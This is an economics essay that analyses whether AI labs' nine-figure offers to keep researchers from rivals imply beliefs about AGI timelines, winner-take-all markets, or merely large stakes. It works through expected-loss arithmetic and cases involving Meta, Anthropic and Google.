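A lab that pays a researcher $100 million purely to keep her from a rival must expect to lose at least $10 billion if the rival wins, assuming she would raise the rival's chance of winning by 1 percentage point. If she would raise it by only 0.1 points, the loss must be at least $100 billion. The implied loss is smaller if the lab also wants her work. If her work is worth $80 million, only $20 million of the pay is for denial, and the implied loss at 1 point falls to $2 billion.

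But the implied loss is larger if she is easy to replace. If the rival had a three-in-four chance of replacing her, as in an earlier example, the loss would have to be four times as large to justify the same payment. A sceptic therefore can't easily claim both that one researcher hardly matters and that labs have ordinary reasons for paying $100 million to deny her to rivals.

Nobody has measured Δ*p*, but team sizes give a rough idea of it. DeepSeek credited about 300 people for V4. Suppose a team of that size has a 50 percent chance of beating a competitor's next model, and would have no chance without its researchers. Each researcher accounts for a sixth of a percentage point on average, so someone six times as important as the average accounts for a full point. Losing her would probably reduce the team's chance by less than that, because her colleagues would cover some of her work.

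Meta (2026) reported a profit of $62.4 billion for 2024 and $60.5 billion for 2025. A loss of $10 billion is about two months of the 2024 profit, and $100 billion is about 19 months. A company would more likely lose such sums gradually. At a discount rate of 10 percent, losing $1 billion a year forever is equivalent to losing $10 billion today. So if the researcher changes OpenAI's chance of success by 1 percentage point, the offer is justified if Meta expects that success to reduce its annual profit permanently by 1.6 percent. If she changes the chance by 0.1 points, the reduction would have to be 16 percent. That would be a serious loss, but a popular assistant that drew people away from Facebook and Instagram could cause it without being AGI.

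Meta's 2024 profit, continued forever without growth, is worth about $624 billion at the same discount rate. If the researcher would change OpenAI's chance of success by less than 0.016 percentage points, or about 1 in 6,000, paying $100 million for denial wouldn't be justified even if OpenAI's success would wipe out that entire business. Meta would have to be worried about something bigger, or be paying for some other reason. For a company that makes $1 billion a year, the threshold is one percentage point, so the reply is more convincing when a smaller company makes the payment.

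### A slice of the market or all of it

The reply conflates three beliefs: that the stakes are high, that the winner takes all, and that AGI is near. The formula makes the first two easy to confuse because it treats the rival's success as an event that either happens or doesn't. In most markets, a competitor with a better product takes only some of the customers.

Suppose a lab expects to earn $100 billion from its market. If the winner takes all and a researcher would raise a rival's chance of winning by 0.1 percentage points, the lab's expected loss is $100 million. If the labs share the market and she would certainly help the rival take 0.1 percent of the lab's earnings, the loss is also $100 million. A lab that cares only about its average profit should pay the same in both cases, so an outsider can't tell from the payment which kind of market it expects.

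A lab that couldn't survive losing its market might pay more in the first case, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim. The payment would then exceed Δ*p* × *L*, so anyone using the formula would overestimate the loss the lab had in mind.

MacLellan (2025), in *What makes people say no to a $100 million job offer?*, reports an argument for expecting a single winner even without AGI. Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, expects one large language model to take the greatest share of the market, which would let its owner spread the cost of building it across hundreds of millions of users. The company can also train the model on those users' ratings of its answers, so the most popular model would improve faster and become harder to catch. If this is right, denying a rival a researcher early on could matter a lot, even if the models never become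 much more than very good assistants.

Executives can also change their views on the number of winners without changing their views on timing. Axios observed in April 2026 that Altman and Amodei both used to signal that the AI race should have multiple winners, but that their tone and tactics now suggested otherwise. Amodei had been predicting rapid progress for years, so he could evidently expect it without committing to a single winner.

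### Paying for a year or two

Because researchers can resign, a lab that pays to keep them from a rival often keeps them for only a year or two. Google paid more than $2 billion in 2024 to bring in Noam Shazeer and part of his Character.AI team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Shazeer left for OpenAI less than two years later, but he worked on Gemini in the meantime, so denial needn't explain the whole sum. Still, one could argue that a company would pay so much for so short a delay only if it thought the next two years would decide the winner. Axios links the fiercer competition for talent to many developers' belief that AGI is near.

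But labs can't buy long delays. Hardly any researcher would agree to stay away from competitors for ten years, and a California court wouldn't enforce such an agreement. A lab that pays for a short delay might have preferred a much longer one.

A short delay can also be worth $100 million in an ordinary market. Suppose having the best model earns a lab an extra $500 million a month, and a researcher would help a rival release a better one a week earlier. Keeping her from the rival is then worth about $115 million. The $500 million is less than a tenth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

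A company may have financial reasons to care especially about the next year. Meta planned capital spending of $115 to $135 billion for 2026, and chips lose value whether or not the company has a good model to run on them. A lab about to sell shares has another reason to worry about competitors' releases. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026 (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*). If a rival's launch just beforehand had lowered the share price by 1 percent, Anthropic would have raised $810 million less.

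One reason for urgency does depend on rapid AI progress. Axios found in August 2026 that some researchers expect to lose bargaining power as AI systems take over more of the work of developing new models. A lab that agreed with them would pay a lot for the next few years of a researcher's time and little for later years. Expecting AI to take over this work is a weaker belief than expecting AGI, since an AI could do most of a machine-learning researcher's job and still be a poor lawyer. Such automation also wouldn't necessarily lower researchers' pay in later years. Epoch AI expects the best researchers to earn even more as they move to managing large numbers of AI systems, because they would then apply their good judgement to far more research.

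### Defensive pay without a vast prize

Pre-emption requires only that competition lower profits. In the earlier patent example, a monopolist would pay up to 20 to keep out an entrant that would share its market. If the entrant would instead take the whole market and earn 36, both firms would pay up to 36, and the price of the patent would rise from 16 to 36.

Winner-take-all returns therefore increase what a company will pay to deny a rival, and a large payment is some evidence of them. But a bigger market also increases what the company will pay. If the original market were twice as large and the firms still shared it, the monopolist would pay up to 40. An outsider would have to know how large the company thinks the market is before inferring how many winners it expects.

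The model of defensive hiring by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, in which a company raises the wage to discourage new competitors, is harder to reconcile with the reply. A higher wage discourages fewer entrants when success would be worth more to them. If potential entrants are equally common at every level of ability, the protection from a given raise falls with the square of what success is worth. When success is worth ten times as much, the same raise keeps out a tenth as many firms, each a tenth as likely to succeed, so it is a hundredth as effective. This defence works best when each improvement is small, which is nearly the opposite of what a lab anticipating AGI expects.

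The model assumes that a successful entrant replaces the incumbent completely, so it can't show that companies would pay defensively without winner-take-all returns, although the prize is control of an ordinary industry. The model also concerns the wage of every researcher, whereas an extreme offer goes to one person. The hoarding model by Benkert and colleagues is closer to such an offer and doesn't require a single winner. In the earlier example, a firm that lost a team to a well-matched rival stayed in business, though its profit fell from 100 to 60.

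### Small chances of vast prizes

The prospect of AGI may lead a lab to pay to keep a researcher from a rival, just as it may lead the lab to pay for the researcher's work, even if the lab thinks AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. Dotan (2025), in *AI Talent Wars Bring Unprecedented Pay Packages as Meta Throws Down*, calls Meta's offers "Pascal's wager", after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is worth any finite stake. Dotan's sources described offers well below the headline figures, from $8 million over four years to $20 million a year, mostly in stock.

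Suppose a lab sees a 2 percent chance that anyone could build AGI within three years, and expects to lose $5 trillion in potential profits if a rival builds it first. Suppose also that, if AGI is possible in that time, hiring a particular researcher would raise the rival's chance of being first by 0.1 percentage points. Keeping her away from the rival is then worth 0.02 × 0.001 × $5 trillion, or $100 million. The lab would be paying entirely because of AGI, even though it was 98 percent sure that no one could build AGI within three years.

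| What the lab fears | Loss | Researcher's effect on the chance | Value of keeping her away | What the lab must believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's product draws away some of its users | $10 billion | 1 point | $100 million | The stakes are large |
| One chatbot takes the whole market | $100 billion | 0.1 points | $100 million | The stakes are large and there will be one winner |
| A rival builds AGI first, within three years | $5 trillion | 0.1 points, if AGI is possible by then | $100 million | There is at least a 2 percent chance of AGI by then |

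The payment is the same in every row, and nobody outside the lab knows the figures behind it.

If labs were confident of a vast prize, one might expect even larger offers. If a lab expected to lose $10 trillion in total to a rival that got there first, it would be worth $100 billion to keep away a researcher who would change the rival's chance by 1 percentage point. That $10 trillion is less than one year of the prize that Epoch AI describes. Two labs that both expected such a loss would bid until one ran out of money. Meta generated $115.8 billion in cash from its operations in 2025, so it could have offered far more than $100 million, though it couldn't have offered $100 billion to many people. An offer of $100 million fits a $10 trillion loss only if the researcher changes the rival's chance by about 0.001 percentage points, or if the lab heavily discounts the possibility of such a loss.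 It fits a $10 billion loss if she changes the chance by 1 percentage point.

Meta has also spent heavily on another distant prize, virtual and augmented reality. Its Reality Labs division, which makes the devices, lost $17.7 billion in 2024 and $19.2 billion in 2025. The 2025 loss was about 300 times a year of Matt Deitke's package. A company willing to lose that much on headsets could make extreme offers to AI researchers without being at all sure that AGI is near.

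### Leaders who expect a lot and refuse to match

If paying for denial shows a belief in early AGI, the leaders who expect powerful AI soonest should be among the most eager to do it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic is a counterexample. In a July 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he described himself as "one of the most bullish" about how fast AI would improve, though he put the chance that models would stop improving within two years at 20 to 25 percent. He also said that talent was "the most important thing" and called the terms AGI and superintelligence "totally meaningless".

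Yet Amodei had told Anthropic's staff that the company wouldn't respond individually to Meta's offers. Anthropic assigns each recruit a level and doesn't negotiate it. Amodei said an employee shouldn't earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Mark Zuckerberg happened to pick them. Fortune (2025) reported his claim that Meta had tried to recruit from Anthropic but had hired far fewer people from it than from other companies.

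Amodei could have refused to match Meta's offers even if he thought a great deal was at stake. If most of his researchers were going to stay anyway, matching would have kept very few more of them from Meta. His fairness rule also made matching extremely expensive. If a researcher with a $100 million offer had 50 equally skilled colleagues, paying them all the same would have cost about $5 billion, a quarter of everything Anthropic had raised by then.

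Other chief executives who refused to match had quite different businesses. MacLellan names Altman and Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD. Su said she couldn't imagine paying nine figures for a new employee, but that pay had to be in the same "zip code" as competitors'. Altman's company reviewed its pay after losing people to Meta, so a company can refuse to match particular offers and still raise everyone's pay.

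Anthropic seems to have kept its policy in 2026. In August, *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews* (Mills, 2026) reported that candidates still couldn't negotiate their pay. An interviewer asked one candidate how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. That month, *Anthropic CEO急了* (新智元, 2026) reported that the company would let people leave rather than match an offer from OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

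But many of the people who stayed became richer than Meta's offers would have made them. At Anthropic's IPO price of $83 a share, employees' stock was worth about $232 billion, or roughly $44 million each. These figures overstate what employees could keep, because they count 1.77 billion shares under option at full price without subtracting what employees must pay to exercise the options (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion*, 2026). The stock is also unevenly distributed. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) gives an estimate that 598 employees, not counting the founders, have more than $100 million each, which is over a tenth of the staff.

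Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion when Meta was making its offers and $1.5 trillion when it went public, about 24 times as much. Shares worth $5 million at the earlier valuation would have been worth about $120 million at the later one, or somewhat less because the company issued new shares in between. Agrawal told MacLellan that many researchers who refused huge offers were betting on this kind of gain. Anthropic therefore didn't have to match offers to keep people who shared its optimism about the company, which an outsider who looked only at offers would have missed.

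Anthropic has also given its founders very large stock grants, though no competing offer seems to have prompted them. Gerut (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* that Dario and Daniela Amodei's 2026 grants would be worth about $505 million each if the company were worth $2 trillion. The other five founders, several of whom are researchers, appear to have received the same. Anthropic's stated reason is equal pay among the founders.

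Anthropic's filing with the American securities regulator shows its beliefs more clearly than its pay does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan as building AI that improves itself, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. This is a direct statement about both the technology and the competition from a lab that won't match a rival's offer, though a company selling shares has reason to sound ambitious.

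Amodei asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them, hoping that those companies will adopt the same practices. Doing so would help them hire the next researcher who cares about such practices. Amodei evidently values better practices at rival labs more than keeping that researcher away from them.
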